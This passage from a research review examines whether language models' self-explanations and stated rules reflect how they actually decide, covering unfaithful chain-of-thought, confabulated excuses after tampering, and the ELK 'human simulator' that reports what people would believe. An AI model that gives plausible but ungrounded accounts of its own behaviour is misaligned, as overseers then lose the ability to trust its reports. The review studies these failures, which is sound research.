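The failure to change the label and the stated rule together is also weaker evidence than it looks. For "not a circle", the patches that flipped the label acted on the words of the new object, in early layers. They could have changed the label for that object without affecting information about the rule elsewhere in the prompt, which the model could still use when asked to state the rule. The researchers ran this test once per rule. They report no check on how often the stated rule changes after an irrelevant edit, and they suspect that the model is too small to both label objects and state rules reliably. The write-up is unfinished, and its second main experiment has no results.

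The result with a different final object is harder to dismiss. A rule should cover every object, so it shouldn't depend on which one came last. The model may sometimes have labeled the two objects differently, which would explain some of the changes. But if its statements changed this easily, they weren't reports of a stable rule, and it may not have had one.

### How a model represents a task it has just learned

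A shared representation requires something inside the model that works like a rule. The best-known candidate is the function vector, which Todd, Li and colleagues found in the output of a few attention heads (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023). Attention heads are the transformer components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. When a prompt demonstrates a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, these heads carry a compact signal for the task. Adding that signal to the model's activity on a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task.

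*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) traced such signals for two simple rules. The prompt shows triples of arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model has to complete a new triple. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, followed the ABA pattern 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. It used largely the same attention heads throughout, with signals up to eight times as strong after ten examples. When Wessel added a function vector to prompts with no examples, accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%, but it fell to 13% when she also disabled the heads that retrieve the final word. The weights already contained the circuit for the rule, and the examples strengthened its input.

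For rules this simple, some internal signal behaves like a rule, but that doesn't mean the model can put it into words. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, translated function vectors into models' output vocabulary and got incoherent lists of tokens, even from vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, compared two sets of attention heads in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The first set carries function vectors. They found the second set, which they call goal heads, by searching in programming tasks for heads that signal which operation the model should write next. They fed the output of each set into a second run of the model, whose prompt contained no examples, but did contain a question about what task the model was performing. Averaged over 39 tasks, the second run stated the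 right rule in 36.2% of cases with the goal heads' output and 1.5% with the function-vector heads' output.

The contrast is sharpest when the task is to give a word's first letter in lower case. The goal heads' output led the second run to name this rule 78% of the time but never made the model apply it, while the function-vector heads made the model apply it 96% of the time. This suggests that the parts of a model that apply a rule can differ from the parts that put it into words. The evidence is limited because a second run with injected activity isn't the same as a model reporting on itself. The researchers also built the method around the goal heads, so the function-vector heads might do better with other settings.

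For some tasks, the model may have no rule to state. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out how three models with three to four billion weights label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for pleasant remarks. At the position of each example's label, the model stores the class of the sentence before it. When a new sentence arrives, about ninety attention heads compare its class with the stored ones and copy the labels of those that match. Zheng and colleagues suspected that some models in their text adventure used a similar lookup over examples. The rule "complaints get 'bar'" would describe the behaviour well, but the model can do the lookup without forming that rule as a whole.

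Gao and Gao also found about two dozen attention heads that make the model less likely to choose whichever label came last. When they disabled these heads, the model favoured the most recent label. The heads help produce each answer, but a rule stated by the model is unlikely to mention them.

A model also doesn't necessarily keep its rule available until someone asks for it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to appear only at the colon just before an answer. In Sen Sharma and colleagues' programming tasks, the model kept returning to the task description instead of carrying its current goal forward. When the researchers changed the information that a larger set of 250 goal heads took from the description, the model wrote the substituted operation about 94% of the time.

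The distinction between a shared representation and fresh inference is not sharp, because a model that infers the rule from the examples each time it needs it may still use the same machinery to state the rule as to apply it. In that case, damage to the machinery would change both the label and the statement, and the statement would be grounded. If the model uses different machinery for each, the label and the statement can disagree without any sign of it in the text.

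### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists found similar gaps in people long before language models existed. According to the Brown project, Reber and Lewis (1977) studied people who had become good at recognising strings generated by a hidden grammar. Surprisingly often, these people couldn't say what guided their choices, or gave an irrelevant reason.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) went further and argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their experiments, summarised in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose between four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people cited differences between the stockings that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions from common assumptions about why someone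 would choose a thing, which is close to fresh inference as the term is used here, because an onlooker could apply the same assumptions equally well.

In the best-known reply, Smith and Miller (1978) argued that the useful question is when people have access to their own mental processes, not whether they ever do. They also objected to the kind of evidence used, because an effect of position shows up only when a researcher compares many choices, and someone who makes one choice never sees that comparison. Similarly, a model is given one prompt, without the answers it would have produced if the prompt had been different. To mention a cause like position correctly, it would have to guess well or have some access to its own processing.

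Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) produced a purer case of justification. They asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one and asked for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Wu repeated the trick with 50 people choosing between two AI responses, who missed 91% of 200 swaps. Some of those who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice and not the text in front of them, so the original decision still had some influence on what they wrote.

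Wu also told fifteen language models, without any pressure, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models had an advantage over the people, because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Only four of the fifteen models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and six still caught nearly every error, although the paper's abstract makes the jump sound general. DeepSeek-R1, at least, seems to have relied on rereading its reasons to identify its choice.

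In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) used a program to tamper with the text of 19 models as they wrote it, replacing each "the" with an unrelated word such as "scarf". Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been switched. The test is hard, since nothing warns the models of tampering and the program also garbles their comments on the odd word. Some replies blamed a typo, a mistake in the user's question or a joke of the model's own. One model apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" instead of "Rowboat." That model never chose "rowboat", so it had no process behind the choice to report, and its explanation can only have come from reading the text and finding an excuse for it.

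### Causes that models leave out

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that a language model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In one set-up, they arranged the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then leaned towards (A) on new questions and wrote step-by-step reasoning to support it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. Although the reasoning came before the answer, as it does in the statement-first route, the pattern had influenced the reasoning, which justified an answer the model already favoured. The order of the text therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning produced the answer.

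Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, ran a similar test on small recent models, which explained their answers after giving them. Before each question, the models read that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

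Eftekharizadeh points out two possible reasons for this omission. The model may write its explanation without using any information about the expert's influence, or it may use that information but leave it out of the text. Reading more explanations can't show which is correct, and Eftekharizadeh's tests of the models' internal activity didn't settle the question.

A model that does name a bias isn't much easier to interpret. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models guessed which answer a teenager had written, were told which one it was, and then explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions. In separate sessions, it was the least accurate and most confident of the six. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as reports of the model's judgment. But the results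 fit the opposite conclusion just as well, because DeepSeek V4 may have relied heavily on stereotypes and described this accurately.

### Can a self-explanation be grounded at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model can't report how it produced an answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the model predicts one token after another, just as it did for the answer. The explanation comes from a second run of the same program, which doesn't inspect the first. If the second run has no access to the weights, activations or training data behind the answer, its text can't reflect them. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they appear to describe. He wants chatbots to add a disclaimer when users ask for an explanation.

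The argument depends on that condition. When a transformer computes a new token, its attention heads read internal states from earlier positions, not only the words there. So when the model explains an answer, it has access to some of what it computed to produce it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses this information.

Lindsey tested this by forcing a model's reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asking whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the activity pattern for "bread" into the model's processing before the forced reply, Claude Opus 4.1 became much less likely to call it an accident. Lindsey used the pattern for an unrelated word as a control, and injecting the "bread" pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The text before the model's answer was the same each time, so the answer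 depended on the model's earlier internal state. Sarkar's argument rules out that kind of dependence.

The same experiment also supports Sarkar's suspicion of explanations. Once Opus 4.1 had accepted "bread" as its own, it made up a reason for thinking of the word, then backed away from that reason as too odd. In another example, the invented reason was more plausible and the model asserted it confidently. The model's false claim that it had meant the word was grounded in its internal state, but it invented the reason both times. In a related experiment, the model noticed and identified injected concepts only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings, and Lindsey describes failure as the norm. "Cannot" is therefore too strong, but a user will usually be safer assuming that a given self-explanation is ungrounded than trusting it.

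Sarkar also sets a stricter standard for explanations than a stated rule has to meet. Sarkar holds that a real explanation refers to things like activations or training data, though he grants that people rarely explain themselves at that level. The rule "contains an animal word" doesn't mention activations, but it is still grounded if the model would have written something else had a different process produced the labels.

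### Is it enough for the statement to predict behaviour?

One could argue that the source of a stated rule doesn't matter as long as the statement tells users what the model will do. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers some support for this view. It treats a justification as another output, judged by whether it is correct about its subject, and notes that a grounded and an ungrounded speaker can produce the same text.

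*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predicted a model's behaviour better when they had its explanations of its own answers. Explanations of the same answers by a model from a different family helped less, in all five families tested. The paper takes this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on information about itself that outsiders lack. However, a model could have the same advantage without privileged access if it inferred the explanation afresh, because it would be using the same weights, with the same tendencies, that produced the answer.

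Relying on prediction becomes a problem when the behaviour changes. Suppose a company uses a model to mark customer complaints as urgent. Its prompt contains twenty labelled complaints, and the urgent ones all describe a safety hazard and all happen to be in capital letters. The model decides by whether a complaint describes a hazard. When the company asks for its rule, the model rereads the twenty complaints and answers that hazards are urgent. The rule predicts 980 of the labels on 1,000 new complaints, so the statement is accurate and useful even though it is ungrounded.

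Then the provider updates the model, and the new version labels a complaint a hazard only if it is written in capital letters. When asked for its rule, it rereads the same twenty complaints and gives the same answer as before. Suppose the next 1,000 complaints include 50 hazards, 30 of them in ordinary lower case, and none of the other 950 complaints is in capitals. The model misses 30 of the 50 hazards, but the stated rule still predicts 97% of the model's labels, one percentage point lower than before the update.

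A grounded statement would have changed when the process did, perhaps to mention capital letters. It might still have been vague or incomplete, but it would have given the company some warning. An ungrounded statement works equally well if the model's behaviour and the complaints both stay as they were when the company tested them. Otherwise the company has to repeat its tests after every update, including enough complaints that describe hazards in lower case, and it then learns what the model does from the tests rather than from the statement.

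## Training on correct rules and human-written reasons

The most direct way to improve how a model states rules is to fine-tune it on good statements. Training a model on written reasons as well as answers is called rationale supervision. The reasons usually come from people who saw both the question and the right answer. To train a model to state rules, the data would be prompts containing labelled examples, with each prompt paired with the rule that generated its labels.

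### What the loss rewards

Training by imitation makes the target text more probable. The quantity it reduces is called the loss:

loss = −[ln p(first token) + ln p(second token) + … + ln p(last token)].

Each p is the probability the model assigns to one token of the target, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. The loss is zero if the model is certain of every token. The model's own labels don't appear in the formula, so a model that labels by the letter z and a model that labels by the word "lizard" get the same loss if they give the target sentence the same probability.

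Suppose the intended rule is "contains 'lizard'", but the model labels strings by whether they contain any animal word. Of 100 ordinary strings, 40 contain "lizard", 55 contain no animal word, and 5 contain a different animal word, such as "horse". When asked for its rule, the model answers "contains 'lizard'" and is marked correct, because that is the target answer. The stated rule is faithful to the extent that it matches the model's own labels, which it does on 95 of the 100 strings but on none of the 5 where the two rules differ.

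Training would also penalise this model for describing itself accurately. If it gives the target a probability of 0.1 because it is more likely to write "contains an animal word", its loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. Loss is the only measure the training uses, so this counts as an improvement even though the model has replaced a true statement about itself with a false one.

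The developer could avoid this by also training the model to label the horse strings until its labels follow the "lizard" rule. The target would then describe both the model's behavior and the task.

### Training GPT-3 on correct rules

Sherburn and colleagues took this approach, training the model's behaviour and then its statements. They started with the largest version of GPT-3, which labelled more than 90% of ordinary strings correctly for only 5 of their 29 kinds of rule. Rewording the prompt, adding examples and asking for a chain of thought made little difference. Fine-tuning on 300 labelling problems, each with 32 labelled strings in the prompt, raised that number to 20. They kept ten kinds of rule that the model now applied reliably and fine-tuned it on 500 more problems with edited strings. For each of the ten, the resulting model labelled at least 96% of ordinary strings and 92%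 of edited strings correctly.

The model's behaviour matched the intended rules less closely on unfamiliar edits. The researchers left one kind of edit out of the training and then tested the model on it. Accuracy stayed above 90% for all ten rules when the edit was an instruction such as "Label this as True", but for only six when the edit put spaces inside words and three when it added formatting symbols such as asterisks. The intended rules therefore described the model's behaviour well, but not perfectly.

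The researchers then trained the model to state its rules. In the free-form version, they fine-tuned it on 500 correct statements of nine of the rules, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each rule. In the multiple-choice version, they held out two rules at a time so that the model couldn't find the answer by elimination. Before this training, the model's free-form score was 0% on all ten rules. The table shows the results on held-out rules. W and W′ stand for particular words.

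| Rule | Picked the right rule of two, before | Picked the right rule of two, after | Wrote the right rule, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W at least k times | 77.3% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Contains W | 59.7% | 95.2% | 5% |
| Contains W and W′ | 83.7% | 94.6% | 0% |
| Does not contain W | 16.5% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Repeats W and contains W′ | 64.5% | 85.8% | 0% |
| Contains W and a digit | 68.2% | 76.0% | 15% |
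| Starts with W | 32.4% | 74.1% | 0% |
| Does not start with W | 8.3% | 72.9% | 0% |
| Ends with W | 44.2% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Contains W and W′ in sorted order | 81.1% | 49.6% | 40% |

The average multiple-choice score rose from 54% to 79%, while the average free-form score rose from 0% to 6%. Part of the multiple-choice gain may have little to do with knowing the rule. Before training, the model scored 16.5% and 8.3% on the two negative rules, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it regularly preferred the wrong option, perhaps because it avoided sentences with "not". Training could raise those scores just by removing that preference. The easiest rule also depended on the test, since the rule with the best free-form score had the worst multiple-choice score after training.

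In its wrong answers, the model often found the right word but put it into the kind of sentence it had practised. When the rule was that a string contains "throw" at least three times, the model wrote that the string repeats the word "throw" and contains the word "throw". That is the form of another rule in the collection, "repeats W and contains W′", with the same word in both places. When the rule was "starts with 'oh'", the model wrote that the string contains "oh" and "less" in alphabetical order. Some of its wrong answers, though, resembled nothing in the training data.

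Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their experiment. GPT-3 was the largest model they could fine-tune in mid-2023, the 500 examples covered only ten kinds of rule, and they think it plausible that they didn't try hard enough. Paraphrasing the training statements raised the score on "contains W" from 5% to 15%, but that is a difference of two answers on 20 test problems. Adding worked reasoning made no difference. They also suggest, but didn't test, that training on labels may have done little more than attach a simple classifier to the model's final layer, which the model would be unable to describe.

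The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what such training would do for a current model. It does show that a model can apply a rule almost perfectly, and be trained on correct statements of similar rules, yet remain unable to state the rule it applies. The 32 labelled strings were still in the prompt, so the model could have succeeded by inferring the rule again from them, but it failed to do so.

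### Human-written reasons and accuracy

Most research on rationale supervision deals with reasons for individual answers, not general rules. Training on such reasons could make a model more accurate, reduce its reliance on misleading shortcuts, or make its reasons more faithful to what it does. A model can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one pair labeled "contradiction", an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The annotator explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

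Their main model learned to label and to explain at the same time by minimising

total loss = α × (label loss) + (1 − α) × (explanation loss),

where α sets the balance and 0.6 worked best. The label loss compares the model's label with the correct one, and the explanation loss compares its explanation with the annotator's. Nothing compares the explanation with how the model chose its label. During training, the part of the model that wrote explanations always received the correct label, even when the classifier would have chosen a different one. In those cases, the model was practising how to justify an answer it wouldn't have given.

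Accuracy was 84.0% both with and without explanations, which Camburu and colleagues present as a success. But when they read the model's explanations for 80 pairs that it had labelled correctly, only 35% were right. An alternative design that wrote the explanation first and chose the label from the explanation alone got 64% of explanations right, but lowered accuracy to 81.7%. On sentence pairs from other kinds of writing, the main model still labelled 57% correctly, well above chance for three labels, but fewer than 2% of its explanations for correct labels were right. Current models write much better explanations than these small networks, which were of a type that transformers have since replaced, but the last result still shows that labelling can carry over to new material when explaining does not.

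Explanations can also go into the prompt, without any training. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, report that Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found explained examples improved accuracy only in larger models. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, found a similar split between older and newer models. OpenAI's InstructGPT got 56.8% of the e-SNLI pairs right without explanations and 59.4% when it explained after answering, but only 41.8% when it explained first. Its successor, text-davinci-002, was more accurate on all three tasks in the paper when it explained first, improving from 72.0% to 86.9% on one of them.

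In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared explanations from different sources. They gave four models six solved examples per prompt, with or without explanations. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models. Only two of the datasets came with human explanations.

| Task | No explanations | Model's own | Human | GPT-4o-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
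| Everyday questions | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | n/a | 80.1% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | n/a | 90.0% |
| Judging causes | 61.9% | 65.0% | n/a | 65.0% |
| School mathematics | 72.4% | 69.0% | n/a | 76.8% |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often help, and the table as a whole supports this, but human explanations lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on one dataset and raised it by only 0.2 on the other. The large gains are on logic and sarcasm. On logic, asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples raised accuracy from 51.6% to 80.6%, so some of the benefit may come from having the models write out their steps.

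The researchers got the "model's own" explanations by choosing questions the model had got wrong, giving it the right answer and asking it to explain that answer, so these weren't self-reports. Explanations from GPT-4o-mini, a different model from three of the four in the study, helped more than the model's own on four of the six tasks. GPT-4o-mini couldn't report how another model reached an answer, so an explanation can help a model without describing that model. The content of the explanations still matters, because accuracy was about 10 points lower on average when the researchers shuffled GPT-4o-mini's explanations among the examples than when each explanation matched its example.

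### Human-written reasons and shortcuts

Even if training on reasons doesn't raise accuracy, it might teach a model to reach its answers in a better way. Ross and colleagues tested this by training more than 700 small models, either on labels alone or on labels followed by human-written reasons. The sentence pairs behind e-SNLI contain many shortcuts, which let a model guess the label without comparing the two sentences. The word "sleeping" in the second sentence tends to go with contradiction, and "outdoors" with implication. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on "hard" pairs, for which the shortcuts give the wrong label.

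With 1,000 training examples, training on reasons raised the accuracy of the model BART-large on hard pairs from 73.8% to 75.9%. When the researchers shuffled the reasons so that they no longer matched the examples, accuracy fell to 71.3%, so the benefit depended on more than the extra text. These differences are only about one and a half to two times their standard errors. With larger training sets, the effect often reversed, and training on reasons made many of the models rely more on shortcuts. Larger models within a family generally did better, but the largest had only 774 million weights, so the results may not hold for current models.

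The kind of reason also mattered. On everyday questions, reasons why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while reasons why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. People wrote both kinds, and both were about the question, so human-written reasons are not uniformly good or bad for a model.

The reversal is worrying for self-reports. An annotator would never explain a contradiction by saying that the second sentence contains the word "sleeping". So a model that relies on this word but has learned to imitate annotators will give a sensible reason that doesn't mention it. Ross and colleagues didn't compare the models' reasons with the shortcuts the models used. But if training makes a model more dependent on shortcuts and better at writing human reasons, its explanations will become less faithful and more convincing to readers.

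### Do the reasons describe the model?

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested whether a model's labels and reasons are connected. They point out that a large model could learn to label and to imitate human reasons equally well without using shared information. They fine-tuned T5, a Google model with 220 million weights, to do both, and ran two tests.

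In one test, they added random noise to the model's representation of the question. Labels and reasons both withstood small amounts of noise and broke down at about the same noise level. In the other, they found the words that most influenced the label, removed them from the data and retrained the model. This hurt the model's reasons more than removing random words did. Labels were likewise hurt more when the words removed were those that most influenced the reasons.

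T5 passed both tests, but a model that inferred its reasons afresh, instead of reporting how it reached its answer, would probably pass them too. Enough noise makes a question unreadable, so the model can neither answer it nor explain an answer to it. At the noise level where T5's labels and reasons failed, it explained one answer with "a hamburger is a hamburger". Answering a question and explaining somebody else's answer also depend on much the same words in the question, as when someone is asked why people eat hamburgers with friends. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, which seems right.

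Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for explanations that contradict each other. They took an explanation from a model trained on e-SNLI, such as "Snowboarding is done outside", and reversed it with a simple rule. Another network then proposed a new second sentence for the input pair that might lead the model to write the reversed explanation. From 9,824 test pairs, they found about 440 distinct contradictions with realistic inputs. In one, the model also wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside" about the same snowboarder.

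Camburu and colleagues point out that neither explanation in a pair has to be a false report, because the model may have reasoned badly and described its reasoning accurately. That is the more likely reading of their experiment, because they used the design that chooses the label from the explanation alone. The absurd sentence about snowboarding therefore did lead to the label, even though it was a terrible reason for it.

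Ye and Durrett found a different fault in models' explanations. In one task, a model read a list of invented facts about who knows whom and answered a question about them. When InstructGPT answered first and explained afterwards, 95% of its explanations supported its answer, but only 52% were true to the text. The false explanations mostly came with wrong answers. The model may have been justifying answers it had already given, or it may have misread the text before answering and then accurately reported its misreading.

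Better measures of faithfulness would help settle such cases, but Dhaini and colleagues found that two automatic tests disagreed on about half of the explanations. Part of this disagreement comes from their setup, which counted only the top quarter of scores on one test as faithful. If the other test passes half of all explanations, two unrelated tests would also disagree half the time. The result is still discouraging, because anyone who used just one of these tests to pick explanations for training would get a selection that depended heavily on the choice of test.

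They also tested whether a model's more faithful explanations were more useful in its prompts. Choosing the explanations that scored highest on the first test improved accuracy by one point on average. However, a Llama model with 70 billion weights gained 35 points on school mathematics, and without that case the average would have been a loss of half a point.

### Saying what a person would believe

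These studies leave open what a model learns from training on human-written statements. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two possibilities using an imaginary vault, in which an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine although the diamond is gone. The system's predictions may depend on information about the tampering that nobody can see in the picture. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple situations in which people know the answer.

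One reporter that would do well in training is a direct translator, which puts what the system knows into human terms. Another is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video. Both give the right answer in the simple situations. When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

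The same argument applies to a model that learns to state its rule:

1. Imitation training rewards a statement for matching the target, and for nothing else.
2. The person who writes the target can see the examples and perhaps the model's labels, but not the process that produced those labels.
3. A model can match the target by putting the rule it uses into words, or by predicting what such a person would write.
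4. If the person is right about the model, both methods produce the same sentence and get the same loss. If the person is wrong, only the prediction matches the target.
5. The two methods give different answers when the model's behaviour isn't what a person would expect, and those are the cases in which an honest report would be most valuable.

If all this is right, training can produce a model whose explanations sound accurate in every test its developers thought of but don't reveal when its behaviour is strange. For the model that labels by animal words, for example, direct translation gives "contains an animal word", which the training penalises, while human simulation gives "contains 'lizard'", which gets full marks.

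The argument shows that the loss doesn't favour honest reports, but not that training will produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that translation is the more natural solution, because the system has already worked out what is going on and the reporter only has to read it off. The outcome therefore depends largely on which method is easier to learn. When the labelled examples are in the prompt, predicting what a person would write looks easier, because pretraining has already taught the model what people write after seeing a list of examples. Translation requires the model to find the state behind its labels and put that state into words, but it could become relatively easier if the rule is hard to guess from the prompt.

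### Limiting the targets to rules the model follows

The vault is a harder case than stated rules in one important respect, because nobody can check what happened out of the camera's sight, while a developer can check whether a stated rule predicts a model's labels. Before using "contains 'lizard'" as a target, the developer can run the model on strings about horses and on strings that misspell "lizard". If the model's labels don't fit the rule, the developer can drop the target or change the model's behaviour first, as Sherburn and colleagues did. The remaining targets are close to faithful, and the training no longer rewards the model for describing itself falsely.

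This is a good reply to part of the worry, because it removes the advantage that a human simulator gets when people are wrong about the model. But it doesn't give direct translation any advantage. Christiano and colleagues note that even if people never make a mistake, the human simulator and the direct translator behave identically in training and have the same loss.

Careful selection could even make the problem worse. The GPT-3 experiment used only the ten kinds of rule that the model applied reliably. It left out the other nineteen, for which an honest statement would most often have differed from the intended rule. A model trained on the ten never sees an example in which the right reply is that its labels follow a rule other than the intended one, so it can do perfectly in training by stating whatever rule fits the examples.

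One could try to break the tie by rewarding statements that depend on the model's internal state. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which also created the vault example, discusses a proposal of this kind and a way it could fail. The reporter could treat the internal state as a source of random numbers and use them to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. In the lizard task, where three rules fit the four example strings, a model could pick one of the three according to some irrelevant feature of its internal activity. Its statement would change whenever a researcher altered that activity, but would still be unrelated to how the model labels strings.

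Better training data would need to include cases where the model's behaviour differs from what a reader of the prompt would guess. For example, a developer could train one copy of a model to label strings by "lizard" and another by "animal word", then show both copies the same four strings and require each to state a different rule. Neither copy could succeed just by predicting what a person would write after reading the prompt. The developer would have to take the target statements from each copy's measured behaviour, because the right statement would depend on how that copy labels new strings.

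## Training on the model's own measured behaviour

A developer who wants to know whether a word in the input affects a model's answer can change the word and run the model again. Researchers call the edited input a counterfactual. Its outcome shows what the model does, so it can serve as a training target that doesn't rest on anybody's guess about the model's reasons. The procedure has four steps:

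1. Run the model on an input several times and record how often it gives each answer.
2. Make one edit to the input, run the model again and record its answers again.
3. If the answers shifted clearly, the target statement is that this edit would change the model's answer. If they hardly shifted, the target is that it wouldn't.
4. Show the model the original input and its own answer, describe the edit, ask whether the answer would change, and reward the reply that matches the record.

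Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, count a shift of at least 50 percentage points as a change and a shift of at most 15 as no change, and discard the cases in between. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 was asked about a short function that returns a random whole number. In 26 of 30 replies, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 replies. The training target is therefore that renaming the parameters would change the model's answer. An annotator who saw only the mistake might well have attributed it to bad arithmetic.

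### Measured labels for the lizard task

Suppose three models each see the four labelled strings from the lizard task and a new string, "cloud lizard spoon grass door". One model labels by the word "lizard", another by animal words and the third by the letter z, so all three label the new string True. The developer then edits the new string and runs each model again. The table shows each model's new label and the resulting target.

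| Edited string | Model that labels by "lizard" | Model that labels by animal words | Model that labels by the letter z |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloud horse spoon grass door | False: would change | True: would not change | False: would change |
| cloud frozen spoon grass door | False: would change | False: would change | True: would not change |
| cloud table spoon grass door | False: would change | False: would change | False: would change |

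All three models get the same prompt and the same question about the horse string, but the correct reply is different for the animal model, so a human simulator would sometimes be wrong. The "table" edit doesn't help detect a human simulator, because the correct reply is the same for every model.

The developer can also use these records to choose a target for the stated rule, by checking how often each candidate rule agrees with the model. For the animal model, "contains an animal word" agrees on all four strings (the original and its three edits), "contains 'lizard'" on three and "contains the letter z" on two. The target is therefore the animal rule, which training on the intended rule would have penalised. Choosing a real target would take many more strings, including ones with other animals and misspellings.

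Editing the examples in the prompt tests how the model arrived at its rule. Suppose a model labels strings by whether they contain "lizard", so it answers False to "quiet horse lamp stone ring". The developer then changes the second example from "song bread lizard field rain" to "song bread rabbit field rain" and keeps its label True, so "contains 'lizard'" no longer fits all the examples. If the model now answers True to the horse string, it is trained to say that changing the second example would change its answer. If it still answers False, it is trained to say that the change would not affect its answer. The developer has to run the model to find out which target is correct, because a model may keep to a rule that one example contradicts.

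Editing the prompt can also reveal influences that no rule about the strings would include. Gao and Gao found attention heads that make a model less likely to repeat the most recent label. A developer could swap the last two examples, record whether any of the model's labels change, and train the model to report the result.

Running each of the four strings above ten times means 40 short runs, which take very little compute. Even so, no published study appears to have trained a model this way on rules it learned from examples in the prompt. Researchers have instead edited hints, instructions and single words in questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about stated rules.

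### Explanations that keep up with the model

Training a model to describe its behaviour changes its weights, which may change the behaviour. By the end of training, the labels may describe a model that no longer exists. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem in Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba with eight billion weights. They measured its behaviour once, before training, and then minimised

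total loss = explanation loss + λ × drift penalty.

The explanation loss is the usual imitation loss, applied to statements such as "the response would change to B". The drift penalty measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's. Its weight, λ, was 1 in the main runs.

In each of three tasks, the researchers trained the model to state how its answer would differ without a cue, a piece of text that might sway it. For multiple-choice questions, the cue was a line such as "Hint: A". For Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly, it was an instruction placed before the story. For requests that a model might refuse, the cue described the user, for example as a sex-education teacher preparing materials for adults.

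When the researchers gave the original model a few worked examples in the prompt, only 14% to 18% of its explanations were right. After training, its explanations on new multiple-choice questions matched the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time and the trained model's own behaviour about 88% of the time, even though every training label described the original model. Where the two models' behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its own behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions, 82% on Reddit posts and 63% on refusals.

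Without the drift penalty, the result reversed. The model's behaviour moved much further from the original, and its explanations matched the old labels better than they matched its new behaviour. A developer who checked these explanations only against the training labels would have overestimated how well the model described itself.

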